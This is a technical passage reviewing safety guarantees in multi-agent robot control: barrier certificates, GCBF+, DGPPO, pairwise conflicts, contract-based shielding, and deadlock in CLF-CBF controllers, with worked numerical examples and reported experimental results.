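|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 10.4 / 8.8 | 4.5 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 1.0 |
| MACPO | 9.1 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 / 7.0 | 22.8 / 4.5 | 21.2 / 2.2 |
| Equal shares (variant with the most safe successes) | 75.3 / 5.6 | 73.3 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 0.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 / 35.6 | 55.4 / 16.2 | 17.4 / 3.5 |

These are averages over six training seeds, with 500 starting positions for each. SafeDiSTL completed the most episodes safely in every setting. With two or three obstacles, though, robots given equal shares avoided violations more often, mostly in episodes where they didn't reach the goal. The unequal division seems to help the robots finish the task more than it helps them stay safe.

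The robots in this task observe the positions and velocities of the package and all three robots, and the positions of the obstacles, so a lack of information can't explain why SafeDiSTL violated the constraint in 82.6% of episodes with three obstacles. A trained policy can still be unsafe when it has access to the joint state, even though that access makes a joint safety proof possible.

In another task, four robots had to pass through two gaps without losing contact with one another. The constraint limits the longest link in the shortest network that connects them all, so it can't be reduced to a constraint on a fixed pair of robots. SafeDiSTL stayed within the limit in 54.7% of episodes, slightly below MAPPO-Lagrangian's 56.6%, but 43.9% of its episodes were both safe and successful, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

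In a traffic simulation, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central area. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, and the centre spent 0.3% as much time above its limit. A variant with equal shares performed similarly, at 78.6% and 0.5%, so the unequal division doesn't explain the result here. MACPO never exceeded the limit but completed only 47.6% as many trips as MAPPO. It had also come close to zero cost in its original tests, yet it violated the constraint in more than 90% of the transport episodes, so a low measured cost in one task is weak evidence of safety in another.

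### When two joint states look the same

Even an ideal learning algorithm can't make up for some kinds of missing information. For each joint state $x$, let $U_i(x)$ be the set of inputs for agent $i$ that leave the team able to avoid a violation. Suppose two joint states $x$ and $x'$ give the agent the same observation, but $U_i(x)$ and $U_i(x')$ have no input in common. A policy based only on that observation must choose the same input in both states, so it is unsafe in at least one.

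Choosing at random doesn't help much. The probabilities of picking an input from $U_i(x)$ and from $U_i(x')$ add up to at most 1, so in one of the two states the agent fails at least half the time. Memory helps only if the agent's earlier observations differed. Centralised training doesn't remove the problem either. A critic that receives the joint state can learn that $x$ and $x'$ require different actions, but the deployed policy still can't distinguish them.

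In an example constructed for this report, a robot is in the middle of a one-lane corridor 20 m long. It moves at up to 1 m/s and detects objects within 5 m. A cart without brakes approaches at 2 m/s from 12 m away, either from the left or from the right. To get out in time, the robot must start moving away from the cart within one second. But the cart comes within detection range only after 3.5 seconds if the robot waits, or after about 2.3 seconds if it happens to drive towards the cart. At the one-second deadline, the robot must go right if the cart is coming from the left and left if it is coming from the right, but it cannot yet tell which case it is in.

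No policy can keep the robot safe at that point. The designer can only prevent the situation, for instance by keeping robots out of the corridor while a cart may be near. This is often possible, and when it is, missing information makes the team slower rather than unsafe.

In another example constructed for this reference, two agents approach each other head-on along a single track at 10 m/s each. Each can brake at up to 5 m/s², and they detect each other when they are 15 m apart. Each needs $10^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ m to stop, so together they need 20 m. In terms of the braking barrier above, $h = 15 - 20 = -5$ m when they first detect each other. Even if both immediately brake as hard as they can, they collide one second later, each still moving at 5 m/s.

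With the joint state, they could start braking while they were still at least 20 m apart. Without it, they can limit their speed in advance. Two agents at speed $v$ need $v^2/5$ metres to stop, and this fits within 15 m if

$$v \le \sqrt{75} \approx 8.66 \text{ m/s} .$$

With only local information, the agents in this example stay safe but travel more slowly, taking about 115 seconds to cover a kilometre of empty track instead of 100. If they take 0.2 seconds to react, the speed limit drops to 7.72 m/s.

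The speed limit works because it is safe in every joint state that the agent can't rule out. An empty view may mean an empty track or an oncoming agent just beyond 15 m, and 8.66 m/s is safe in both cases. But both agents must obey the limit. If one travels at 8.66 m/s and the other at 10 m/s, they need a combined 17.5 m to stop, which is more than the 15 m at which they see each other, so they collide. Distributed barrier proofs therefore have to state what each agent may assume about the others.

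Composed stability proofs can tolerate an unseen influence more easily than safety proofs can, because the influence's effect only has to fade. In the small-gain example above, the bound on $V_1$ more than doubled before it fell, and the pair was still asymptotically stable. A safety proof has to leave enough room beforehand for the largest unseen influence at the worst possible moment, because a collision can't be undone.

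## Proving safety from local observations

The two agents on the single track could stay safe without knowing the joint state because both kept to 8.66 m/s and each detected the other from 15 m away. Similarly, in safety proofs for local controllers, each agent enforces a condition on what it can measure nearby, and the proof assumes that its neighbours do the same.

The proof is not circular, even though A's safety depends on B's behaviour and B's on A's, because if agents ever broke the safety condition, there would have to be a first violation. Until then, every agent's neighbours would have kept the condition, and an agent whose neighbours keep the condition also keeps it, so the first violation cannot happen. The argument requires every agent to take part, to start in a state where the condition holds, and to always have an input that satisfies it.

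### A certificate for every agent

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, gave every agent its own policy and its own barrier function $h_i(o_i)$. Both take as input only the agent's state and the states of the agents within its observation radius. The function must be non-negative wherever the agent may start and negative wherever it is too close to another agent. Wherever $h_i \ge 0$, it must also satisfy

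$$\dot h_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}\,\dot x_i + \sum_{j \text{ near } i} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\,\dot x_j \ \ge\ -\alpha(h_i) .$$

If every agent meets these conditions and starts with $h_i \ge 0$, no agent ever collides. The proof applies the ordinary barrier argument to each $h_i$ in turn, or to the smallest $h_i$ in the team, which is a barrier function of the joint state. No agent can compute that minimum, but the proof doesn't require any agent to do so.

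Although $h_i$ is local, its rate of change depends on how the neighbours move, and a neighbour may be reacting to a third agent that agent $i$ cannot detect. The same observation can therefore come with different values of $\dot h_i$, and the inequality has to hold for all of them. This is why Qin and colleagues describe the conditions as a contract among the agents.

Training adjusts the policy and the barrier function together. The loss penalises each sampled observation for which one of the conditions fails or holds by less than a margin of 0.01. The algorithm estimates $\dot h_i$ by simulating one time step and comparing $h_i$ before and after, so the estimate includes the effect of the neighbours' actions. A further term, weighted 0.1, keeps the policy close to a conventional controller that steers towards the goal. The network processes each neighbour separately and keeps only the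 largest value of each feature, so it can handle any number of neighbours, and their order doesn't affect its output.

The proof has a gap when a neighbour comes into view. Qin and colleagues note that $h_i$ may then lack a derivative for an instant, and appeal to a theory of non-smooth barrier functions. This handles kinks in $h_i$ but not jumps. If $h_i$ is 0.1 just before a neighbour appears and $-0.1$ just after, the agent has left its certified set even though the inequality held at every other moment.

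The paper also gives a guarantee for data outside the training set. Suppose training satisfies all the conditions, with the margin, on $z$ sampled trajectories. Then with high probability, the chance $\epsilon_i$ that a new trajectory violates a condition for agent $i$ is below a bound. For suitable classes of functions, the bound shrinks towards zero as $z$ grows.

This bound applies only to new trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, and a new controller changes that distribution. Qin and colleagues retrain repeatedly on data from the latest controller and argue that the mismatch becomes negligible once the process settles, but they leave a systematic analysis to later work. The bound also applies to each agent separately. If $\epsilon_i$ is 0.1% for each of 1,024 agents, adding up the chances gives 102%, which is too large to guarantee anything about the safety of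 the whole team.

In the experiments, 8 agents trained together, and tests ran copies of the trained networks on up to 1,024 agents. The comparison methods were two reinforcement learning algorithms with a penalty for collisions (MADDPG and PIC), one that switches to a backup policy when the learned policy is unsafe (MAMPS), and, for drones, a motion planner (S2M2). With 32 agents, the barrier method still had a high safety rate and reward, while the others did much worse. The reward adds 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for entering a dangerous state, so it reflects both task success and safety.

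The safety rate here is the share of time steps at which an agent is safe, averaged over agents. The table shows this rate for drones in two simulated environments, with and without an online correction. The correction adjusts the policy's action in small steps whenever that action would violate the barrier condition.

| Drones | Maze, corrected | Maze, uncorrected | Tunnel, corrected | Tunnel, uncorrected |
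|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% | 99.88% | 98.66% |
| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% | 99.46% | 97.27% |

With 1,024 drones, a safety rate of 99.56% means that four or five are dangerously close to another drone at a typical moment. Without the correction, about 27 are. Qin and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to test observations at which the learned functions violate the barrier conditions.

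### Neighbours that come and go

GCBF+, the method by Zhang and colleagues whose set-up the first section used, closes the gap at the edge of the sensing range. It represents the team as a graph whose nodes are the agents and the points where their laser beams hit obstacles. Each agent has an incoming edge from every node within its sensing radius $R$. All agents share one function $h$, which takes as input the states of an agent and its nearest nodes.

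The input has a fixed maximum size, because only a limited number of agents fit within the radius without colliding. In the paper's experiments, $R$ is 0.5 and each agent has a radius of 0.05. In two dimensions, area alone limits an agent to at most 120 neighbouring agents.

A graph control barrier function must satisfy the barrier condition for every agent, plus two requirements at the edge of the sensing range. A node at distance $R$ must have no effect on the value of $h$, and the gradient of $h$ with respect to that node's state must be zero. One way to meet both is to build $h$ from a weighted sum over the neighbours,

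$$h = \xi_1\Big(\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\,\xi_2(x_i, x_j)\Big),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are learned functions and the weight $w$ and its slope both vanish at distance $R$. For example, $w = (1 - d/R)^2$ has this property, where $d$ is the distance. With $R = 0.5$, a neighbour that has just come in to 0.45 has a weight of 0.01, and at 0.25 its weight is 0.25. Neighbours fade in and out, so $h$ has neither a jump nor a kink when one crosses the edge.

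The safety proof divides time into intervals during which no agent's set of neighbours changes. Within an interval, the usual barrier argument shows that every agent's $h$ stays non-negative. Because $h$ is continuous, it is still non-negative when the next interval begins, and the same argument applies again. So if the states where every agent has $h \ge 0$ contain no collisions, agents that start in one of those states never collide.

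In practice, GCBF+ gets its weights from graph attention, in which a network learns how much each neighbour matters. The learned weights approached zero near the sensing radius, although the training loss had no term to encourage this. But the attention layer uses a softmax, whose weights are always positive, so the trained function can meet the two edge requirements only approximately, and small jumps may remain.

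Because a neighbour's influence on $h$ fades to zero at distance $R$, an agent that is about to meet another agent has the same certificate value as one that is alone. GCBF+ therefore assumes that $R$ is large enough for an agent to stay safe after it first detects an obstacle.

The single track's detection range of 15 m is short enough that a valid certificate must still limit a lone agent's speed. If $h$ were non-negative for a lone agent at 10 m/s, two such agents could approach each other from out of range, both certified, and crash, which would contradict the theorem. So $h$ must be negative for any lone agent on this track that travels faster than 8.66 m/s, and this limit has to be learned in training.

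### From eight agents to a thousand

The theorem covers a team of any size because the barrier condition for one agent depends only on that agent, its neighbours, and whatever those neighbours react to, all of which lies within $2R$. An agent in a crowd of a million faces the same kinds of local arrangement as an agent in a crowd of a few hundred. Zhang and colleagues contrast the theorem with their earlier method, whose proof held only for a fixed number of agents.

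Training with 8 agents does not by itself certify a team of 1,000. The definition of a graph control barrier function requires the condition to hold in every arrangement that a large team can produce. By the same area count as before, an agent can have up to 440 others within $2R$, so 8 agents can never produce most of these arrangements. The theorem extends a valid certificate to larger teams, but training with a small team provides little evidence that the certificate is valid in dense crowds.

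GCBF+ trained with 8 agents and 8 obstacles. During training, a joint optimisation program like the one in the previous section corrects the control inputs from a simple goal-seeking controller. The policy learns to reproduce the corrected inputs from local observations. Earlier methods imitated the goal-seeking controller itself, which may be unsafe, so the safety and goal terms in the loss conflicted.

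In one set of tests, the area stayed fixed while the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024. The comparison methods were the earlier version of GCBF+, centralised and decentralised hand-written barrier functions, a predictive controller, and InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that also uses graph networks. Computing demands limited the centralised barrier functions to 32 agents, and the decentralised ones and the predictive controller to 256.

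This paper defines the safety rate as the share of agents that never collide during a run, a stricter measure than the time average that Qin and colleagues report. GCBF+ kept the rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents, the best result among the methods in dense settings, but about 200 of 1,024 agents could still collide at that rate.

GCBF+ did worse than some alternatives on a separate measure, the share of agents that reached their goals. That share fell for GCBF+ as the number of agents grew, while it stayed near 100% for InforMARL and the predictive controller, whose safety rates dropped instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GCBF+ agents get stuck in deadlocks, which the goal-seeking controller cannot resolve. GCBF+ still had the highest share of agents that both stayed safe and reached their goals, especially for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics.

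In another set of tests with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% of GCBF+ agents were safe and reached their goals, even with 1,024 agents. These teams had more room than those in the fixed-area tests. In two dimensions, there was 1 agent per unit of area, compared with 0.5 in training and 16 in the densest fixed-area test. The better result is therefore stronger evidence that the policy works in large teams than that it works in crowded ones.

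### Certificates without equations of motion

GCBF+ needs a model of the agents' motion to check a barrier condition, and its training needs a controller that can already reach the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, which needs neither and learns the certificate from experience in discrete time steps.

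It relies on a simple fact about any fixed policy $\mu$. Let $V(x)$ be the smallest safety margin that the system will ever have if it starts at $x$ and follows $\mu$:

$$V(x) = \min_{k \ge 0} h(x_k), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

(The paper uses the opposite sign, with a maximum.) Taking one step removes the present moment from the minimum, so $V$ can stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall. Wherever $V(x_k) \ge 0$, it therefore satisfies the discrete barrier condition

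$$V(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - a)\,V(x_k)$$

for any $a$ between 0 and 1. So every policy comes with a barrier function of its own, and a learner can estimate it by running the policy and recording the smallest margin.

This function automatically accounts for braking limits. A car that is 10 m from a wall and needs 8 m to stop has $V = 2$ m under a policy that brakes fully and a negative $V$ under one that coasts. A bad policy also has a certificate, but its safe set is small.

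The barrier condition lets the learner improve on the policy it started from. With $a = 0.3$, an action that takes $V$ from 2 m to 1.4 m is acceptable, even though the old policy would have kept $V$ at 2 m. If the new policy satisfies the condition for the old $V$ at every state where $V \ge 0$, the old safe set remains forward invariant, and the new policy can improve task performance inside it. The algorithm then estimates $V$ for the new policy and repeats the process.

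Without equations of motion, the learner can't calculate how a change of action would affect the next value of $V$. Instead, it tries random variations and makes those that violate the condition less likely. Only violations count in this part of the loss, so a step that satisfies the condition by a wide margin can't offset one that violates it, as it could in the penalties that average a signed quantity. At states with no violation, the update only improves task performance. To estimate $V$, the algorithm must run the policy a second time without the random variations, which doubles the data it needs.

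In a team, each agent has to estimate its worst future margin from its local observation. The proof that this estimate is a valid certificate assumes that the observation determines the margin. This assumption fails in the corridor from the previous section, because a cart may be approaching a robot that can't yet see it. The assumption is reasonable when the sensing range is long compared with the distances the agents need to react, which is again a condition on $R$.

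A proof in discrete time only compares values at successive steps, so neighbours may enter and leave abruptly as long as the resulting jumps do not break the inequality. Zhang and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore requires an agent to ignore neighbours farther away than $R - 2\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the farthest an agent can travel in one step. With a top speed of 2 m/s and steps of 0.1 seconds, this excludes the outermost 0.4 m of the sensing range, which no neighbour can cross in a single step.

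The experiments compared DGPPO with InforMARL, using several penalties for violations, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, using several settings. They used 3 agents in seven tasks across three simulators, and 5 and 7 agents in one of these tasks. In every task, DGPPO kept nearly 100% of agents safe for the entire run and had the lowest task cost among the methods with comparable safety. It used the same settings throughout. The other methods tended to favour either safety or the task, depending on their settings and the environment.

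When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned certificate with the plain safety margin $h$ in a transport task, the safety rate fell by about 15%. With $a = 1.2$, outside the range the theory permits, the learned policy was unsafe. Both results suggest that the barrier condition contributes to the method's safety. DGPPO also has a theorem for teams of any size, but it requires the condition to hold already for a sufficiently large team, and tests with 3 to 7 agents are far from dense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to satisfy at all states through learning.

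### When pairwise conditions conflict

A barrier for each pair of agents is easier to construct than one for a whole neighbourhood, but satisfying each pair's condition separately may not be enough to guarantee safety. Suppose robot A is 6 m from robot B and moving towards it at 10 m/s. B is standing still, with a wall 1 m behind it. Both robots can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s².

Each pair is safe on its own, but A will hit B whatever they do. A and B are safe as a pair because, if A brakes and B accelerates away, they match speeds after one second, when the gap has shrunk by only 5 m. B and the wall are safe because B isn't moving. If B is 4 m long, A is 11 m from the wall and needs 10 m to stop, so that pair is safe too. But with B in the way, A has at most 7 m to stop, even if B is pressed against the wall.

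Researchers call a region a leaky corner when every pair of agents is in its own safe set but the group has no safe way out. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor et al., 2025) shows this with three simulated air taxis. All three pairs start in safe states and every aircraft tries to avoid the others, but they still come closer than the permitted distance. Computing the exact safe set for three aircraft requires considering all their states together, and this quickly becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

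Choi and colleagues compute two safe sets for each pair of agents. The cooperative set contains the states from which the two agents can avoid each other if both try. The worst-case set contains the states from which one can avoid the other whatever the other does, so it is smaller. They prove that agent $i$ can remain safe if every pair that includes it is in the cooperative set and at most one of those pairs is outside the worst-case set. Agent $i$ coordinates with the neighbour in that pair, and its other neighbours can avoid $i$ whatever it does.

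This adds the assumption that crowding is limited. The limit gives a conflict range, the distance beyond which a pair of agents is always in the worst-case set. For the small drones in the paper, the safety distance is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m. For air taxis with a safety distance of 671 m, the conflict range is about 1.4 km. An agent has to observe farther than its conflict range, and the air taxis observe up to 5 km.

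The result guarantees safety only for agent $i$. Two of its neighbours may both stay clear of $i$ and still run into each other. Choi and colleagues state this limitation and call the full problem open.

In the controller's first layer, reinforcement learning chooses the route, with a penalty when an agent is closing in on more than one neighbour within the conflict range. A second layer picks the neighbour that poses the most urgent risk, and a safety filter corrects the action for that pair alone. The penalty makes crowding less frequent but does not prevent it, so the assumption behind the proof can still fail.

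In its cooperative form, the filter also requires each agent to know the action its neighbour originally intended, because both agents solve the same optimisation program, which includes both intended actions. An agent can't get this information by measuring its neighbour's position and velocity. The two agents must also select each other as their most urgent neighbour. If A selects B but B selects C, B may not make the correction that A's calculation relies on.

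Choi and colleagues report that the layers reduced conflicts with only small increases in travel time and distance. With the small drones, the filter kept all the methods they compared safe, so the layers mainly improved performance. Air taxis are the harder test because they have to fly at 30 m/s or more. They can't stop in the air and wait for a conflict to pass, so they avoid one another largely by turning.

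GCBF+ and DGPPO avoid a separate condition for every pair by learning one function of the whole neighbourhood. A valid function would be negative in a leaky corner. Choi and colleagues object that the work on graph barrier functions does not explicitly examine how the functions learn to handle several constraints at once. During GCBF+ training, the optimisation program that provides the examples can have no solution. The method then relaxes the barrier conditions and adds a large penalty.

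### Neighbours that break the agreement

The simplest agreement between two robots is to share the burden equally. For robots that control their velocity, with the pairwise barrier from the previous section, each robot $i$ enforces

$$n_{ij}^\top u_i \ge -\tfrac12\,\alpha h_{ij} .$$

When two robots each satisfy half of the barrier condition between them, together they satisfy all of it, and neither needs access to the other's next action. The decentralised hand-written barrier functions in the GCBF+ comparison split the condition this way. An obstacle does nothing to avoid a collision, so the robot must satisfy the whole condition itself.

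Equal shares assume that the constraint is symmetric and that both robots observe each other. If one robot detects others at 5 m and the other only at 2 m, the second does nothing for the first 3 m of the approach. Constraint-manifold control, which restricts a policy's choices instead of correcting them afterwards, makes the same assumption. The controller adds a variable $\mu$ equal to the remaining margin $h_{ij}$ and lets the policy choose only motions that keep the two equal. If $\mu$ shrinks no faster than $\alpha\mu$, the margin satisfies the barrier condition. But each robot can steer only itself, so it must observe its neighbour and rely on it to apply the same constraint.

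A robot that follows the agreement can still lose its safety margin if a neighbour does not. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the robots start with a margin of 1 m, the agreement allows each to approach at up to 0.5 m/s at first, and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If one instead approaches at a steady 1 m/s while the other moves at the highest speed allowed, the margin reaches zero in 0.81 seconds, even though the second robot never violates its own condition. To stay safe, the second robot would have to detect the first one's speed and back away, which works only if it is fast enough and has room behind it.

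GCBF+ has the same weakness. Its condition for one agent includes the neighbours' inputs, and Zhang and colleagues say that the condition holds in operation if all other agents follow the policy used in training. They also tested the policy outside this assumption on real drones, by having a person carry a drone-sized obstacle unpredictably among them, no faster than the drones could move. The drones kept clear of the obstacle in the flight shown, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover this case.

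Wrong predictions about neighbours can reduce safety even when all agents cooperate. The predictive controller in the same comparison assumes that neighbours continue at constant velocity. Its safety rate was lowest for agents that can change velocity instantly, for which this assumption is least accurate.

In contract-based shielding, designers state explicitly what each agent may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. Under those assumptions, they compute a shield for each agent, which is a filter that blocks actions that could lead to a violation. The first-failure argument then shows that the team is safe as long as all the contracts hold.

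Three cars, A, B and C, drive in a line at 20 m/s, with A in front and 5 m between them. Each guarantees the car behind it that it will never brake harder than 6 m/s². If all can brake at that rate and react at once, the gaps are safe. Now A brakes at 9 m/s² and stops in 22.2 m. If B stays within its 6 m/s² limit, it needs 33.3 m to stop and hits A. If B can brake at 8 m/s² and does so, it stops in 25 m and misses A, but C, which can brake at only 6 m/s², hits B. Because A broke its guarantee, B has no action that avoids both collisions.

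A designer could require gaps large enough to be safe under the hardest braking any car can physically achieve. This is the worst-case approach, and it takes up more road space. An agreement lets agents move closer together, but the safety proof fails if any agent breaks the agreement.

### Brakes and sensors

An agent can also follow the agreed policy and still crash because its motors can't deliver the input the policy requires. In the GCBF+ tests, the decentralised hand-written barriers with $\alpha = 1$ often required more input than the motors could deliver, and their safety rate fell. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals.

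Another hand-written barrier accounts for the limits directly. For agents with maximum acceleration $u_{\max}$ it requires the closing speed to stay below

$$\sqrt{4\,u_{\max}\,(\|p_i - p_j\| - 2r)} ,$$

which is the highest speed that two agents can remove within the gap if both brake fully. When an agent's constraints conflict, it brakes as hard as it can. This kept nearly 100% of agents safe, although few of them reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions came from the simulation's finite time steps, which the continuous-time proof behind that barrier ignores.

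GCBF+ learns the braking limits from its training labels. It labels a state safe only if a simulation of the current policy stays free of collisions for $T$ steps. States that are collision-free now but lead to a collision within those steps get no label. For most of the vehicles $T$ is 32 and each step is 0.03 seconds, so the simulation covers just under one second. A vehicle that needs two seconds to stop could be heading for an unavoidable crash and still get a safe label. With $T = 4$ the safety rate dropped. With $T = 64$ all agents were safe and 98% reached their goals, but training took longer to converge.

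Missed detections are harder to repair, because all of these proofs assume that an agent observes every neighbour within range. GCBF+ assumes that a new neighbour appears at distance $R$, where its weight is zero. If another drone blocks the view of it until it is at half that distance, its weight jumps from zero to a substantial value. The certificate can then switch abruptly from positive to negative, and the step in the proof that extends safety from one interval to the next fails.

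If the designer knows how long a sensor can fail, a lower speed can make up for it. On the single track, two agents at 8.66 m/s that miss each other for half a second after coming into range use up 8.66 of their 15 m. They have 6.34 m left and need 15 to stop. To allow for an outage of $\tau$ seconds, the speed has to satisfy

$$\frac{v^2}{5} + 2v\tau \le 15 ,$$

which gives 6.51 m/s for half a second. If an outage can last indefinitely, no positive speed is safe when another agent may be on the track.

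In hardware tests of GCBF+, six small drones exchanged positions without a collision in 32 trials, and in another 8 trials among large obstacles. In further flights, drones landed on moving ground robots. These tests show that the policy can cope with real flight dynamics and small tracking errors, although 32 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per trial, at 95% confidence. The tests do not show how the policy copes with poor sensing, because the drones carried no laser scanners. A positioning system supplied their states, and a laptop ran the controller and simulated the laser measurements.

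## Requiring stability and safety together

A team that stands still forever in a safe state meets every safety guarantee in the previous section. To guarantee that the team also reaches its goals, a designer can require every input to meet both a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition. The Lyapunov condition uses a control Lyapunov function, a function $V$ that some input can decrease at every state except the goal. But an input that decreases $V$ may violate the barrier condition.

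### One program with two constraints

The usual approach is a quadratic program that a computer solves again at every moment. For dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, it is

$$\min_{u,\,\sigma}\ \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 + k\sigma^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot V(x,u) \le -cV(x) + \sigma, \qquad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $\dot V(x,u) = \nabla V^\top (f + gu)$ is the rate of change of $V$ under input $u$, and $\dot h(x,u)$ is the same for the barrier function $h$. The input $u_{\text{des}}$ is the one the robot would apply without constraints, such as the output of a learned policy. The constants $c$, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive.

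The slack variable $\sigma$ is the amount by which the solution may miss the required decrease of $V$. It gives the program a solution whenever some input satisfies the barrier condition, even in states where the two inequalities conflict. The barrier condition has no slack, so the safety proof still holds, but the stability proof fails because it needs $V$ to decrease at every state other than the goal. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, note that designers often relax stability in this way when the two conditions conflict.

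The slack can destroy stability even where nothing conflicts. Take a system that drifts away from its goal at zero, $\dot x = x + u$, with $V = \tfrac12 x^2$, $c = 2$, $u_{\text{des}} = 0$ and no obstacle. The input $u = -2x$ would meet the Lyapunov condition with no slack. But the program also penalises large inputs, and its solution gives the closed loop

$$\dot x = x\,\frac{1 - kx^2}{1 + kx^2} .$$

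The system settles $1/\sqrt{k}$ away from the goal, or 0.1 for $k = 100$, and the goal is unstable. Choosing $u_{\text{des}} = -2x$ fixes this because that input satisfies the Lyapunov condition and incurs no penalty.

### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

No choice of $u_{\text{des}}$ or $k$ removes a real conflict between stability and safety. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly, $\dot x = u$, with its goal at the origin and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 centred at $(2, 0)$. Let $V = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and $u_{\text{des}} = -x$, which drives the robot straight toward the goal and meets the Lyapunov condition with $c = 2$. Let $h$ be the distance to the obstacle's surface.

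At $(3, 0)$ the robot touches the obstacle on the side away from the goal. Its desired velocity is $(-3, 0)$. Since $h = 0$ and $h$ increases to the right, the barrier condition is $u_1 \ge 0$, and the closest velocity that satisfies it is $(0, 0)$. The Lyapunov condition is $3u_1 \le -9 + \sigma$, so $\sigma$ must be at least 9 for any safe input, however large the weight $k$. The robot stops, and since nothing in the program changes with time, it stays there and $V$ remains at 4.5. The point $(3, 0)$ is an undesired equilibrium, meaning a state other than the goal where the closed loop comes to rest.

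In this example, without the Lyapunov constraint, only robots that start exactly on the line behind the obstacle get stuck. The program then only corrects the desired velocity, and a robot on the obstacle's surface slides according to $\dot\theta = 2\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle around the obstacle, measured from $(3, 0)$. This motion takes the robot away from $\theta = 0$ on either side. A robot that starts 0.01 radians off the axis gets clear of the obstacle in about 2.9 seconds.

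A flat obstacle is worse than the disc. Suppose the disc is replaced with a wall 1 m thick and 10 m long, centred on the axis, with its far face along $x_1 = 3$. A robot on that face at $(3, 1)$ has desired velocity $(-3, -1)$, and the closest safe velocity is $(0, -1)$, so it slides towards $(3, 0)$ and stops. Every robot that starts directly in front of the wall does the same, and a small push no longer frees it. Restoring the Lyapunov constraint makes the robot slide there faster, because moving along the wall towards $(3, 0)$ is the only safe way to lower $V$ nearby.

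### Deadlock

When the obstacle is another robot, both can end up waiting for each other. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses this problem for robots that control their velocities in the plane. Each robot solves its own optimization program to find the velocity closest to a proportional controller's command, subject to half of the barrier condition for every other robot. The program has no Lyapunov constraint, and reaching the goal enters only through the objective, so here too safety takes priority over progress.

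They define a robot as deadlocked if its program returns zero velocity while the proportional controller still commands motion. Their first theorem shows that two robots end in deadlock if they start on one line with their goals and each goal lies beyond the other robot's start. This holds whatever the controller gains, even if the gains differ. Both robots move freely at first, then the barrier constraint starts to limit one and later the other. Let $h = \|p_1 - p_2\|^2 - D_s^2$, where $D_s$ is the smallest permitted distance. Once the constraint limits both robots, $h$ decays as $\exp(-\gamma t)$, where $\gamma$ is the barrier's rate, so the robots approach the distance $D_s$ ever more slowly and never pass each other.

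A second theorem covers three robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the opposite side of the centre. If the controllers have equal gains and the goals are far enough away, all three robots end in deadlock.

The conditions for an optimal solution of the program explain what holds the robots in place. Let $\hat u_i$ be the velocity that robot $i$'s proportional controller commands. In deadlock,

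$$\hat u_i = \tfrac12 \sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_j - p_i), \qquad \mu_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ can be positive only for neighbours at exactly the distance $D_s$. Grover and colleagues read this as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards the goal cancels the push from the neighbours that the robot touches. Every deadlock therefore lies on the boundary of the safe set.

The same equation shows whether a small push can break a deadlock. A robot that touches one neighbour is stuck only if that neighbour lies exactly in the direction of its goal, so a sideways nudge lets it slide past. A robot that touches two neighbours is stuck if its goal lies anywhere in the angle between them. In the three-robot deadlock, this angle is 60 degrees and the goal is in the middle of it, so turning the triangle by a few degrees leaves all three robots stuck. If a small push separates them, the gaps close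 at the rate $\gamma$ and the deadlock returns near where it was.

Adding random motion, a common remedy, is therefore unreliable. Grover and colleagues reject it because it comes with no guarantee. They instead use the geometry of the deadlocked robots to design a decentralised controller that provably leads them out of deadlock and safely to their goals. For the symmetric triangle, the force balance implies that any such controller must turn the triangle by more than 30 degrees, or pull it apart, before the goal controllers can take over again.

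Grover and colleagues tested their controller on two and three robots in simulation, and on small wheeled Khepera-IV robots. The number of possible deadlock configurations grows combinatorially with the number of robots, so success with three robots is limited evidence that the controller would work with thirty. The analysis also ignores speed limits, and each robot's program includes the positions of all the others. Some shared knowledge may be unavoidable. Grover and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and colleagues that robots cannot avoid deadlock unless they share some information about the global situation.

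### Compatible certificates

$V$ and $h$ are compatible at a state if a single input satisfies both of their conditions there. Compatibility can depend on how fast $V$ must decrease. On the axis behind the disc, the condition $\dot V \le -2V$ requires $u_1 \le -x_1$, and a barrier with $\alpha = 4$ requires $u_1 \ge -4(x_1 - 3)$. Both can hold only if $x_1 \ge 4$, so the conditions conflict in the last metre before the obstacle. If $\dot V \le -0.2V$ is enough, they conflict only in the last 8 cm. At $(3, 0)$, the barrier requires $u_1 \ge 0$, so $V$ cannot decrease at all.

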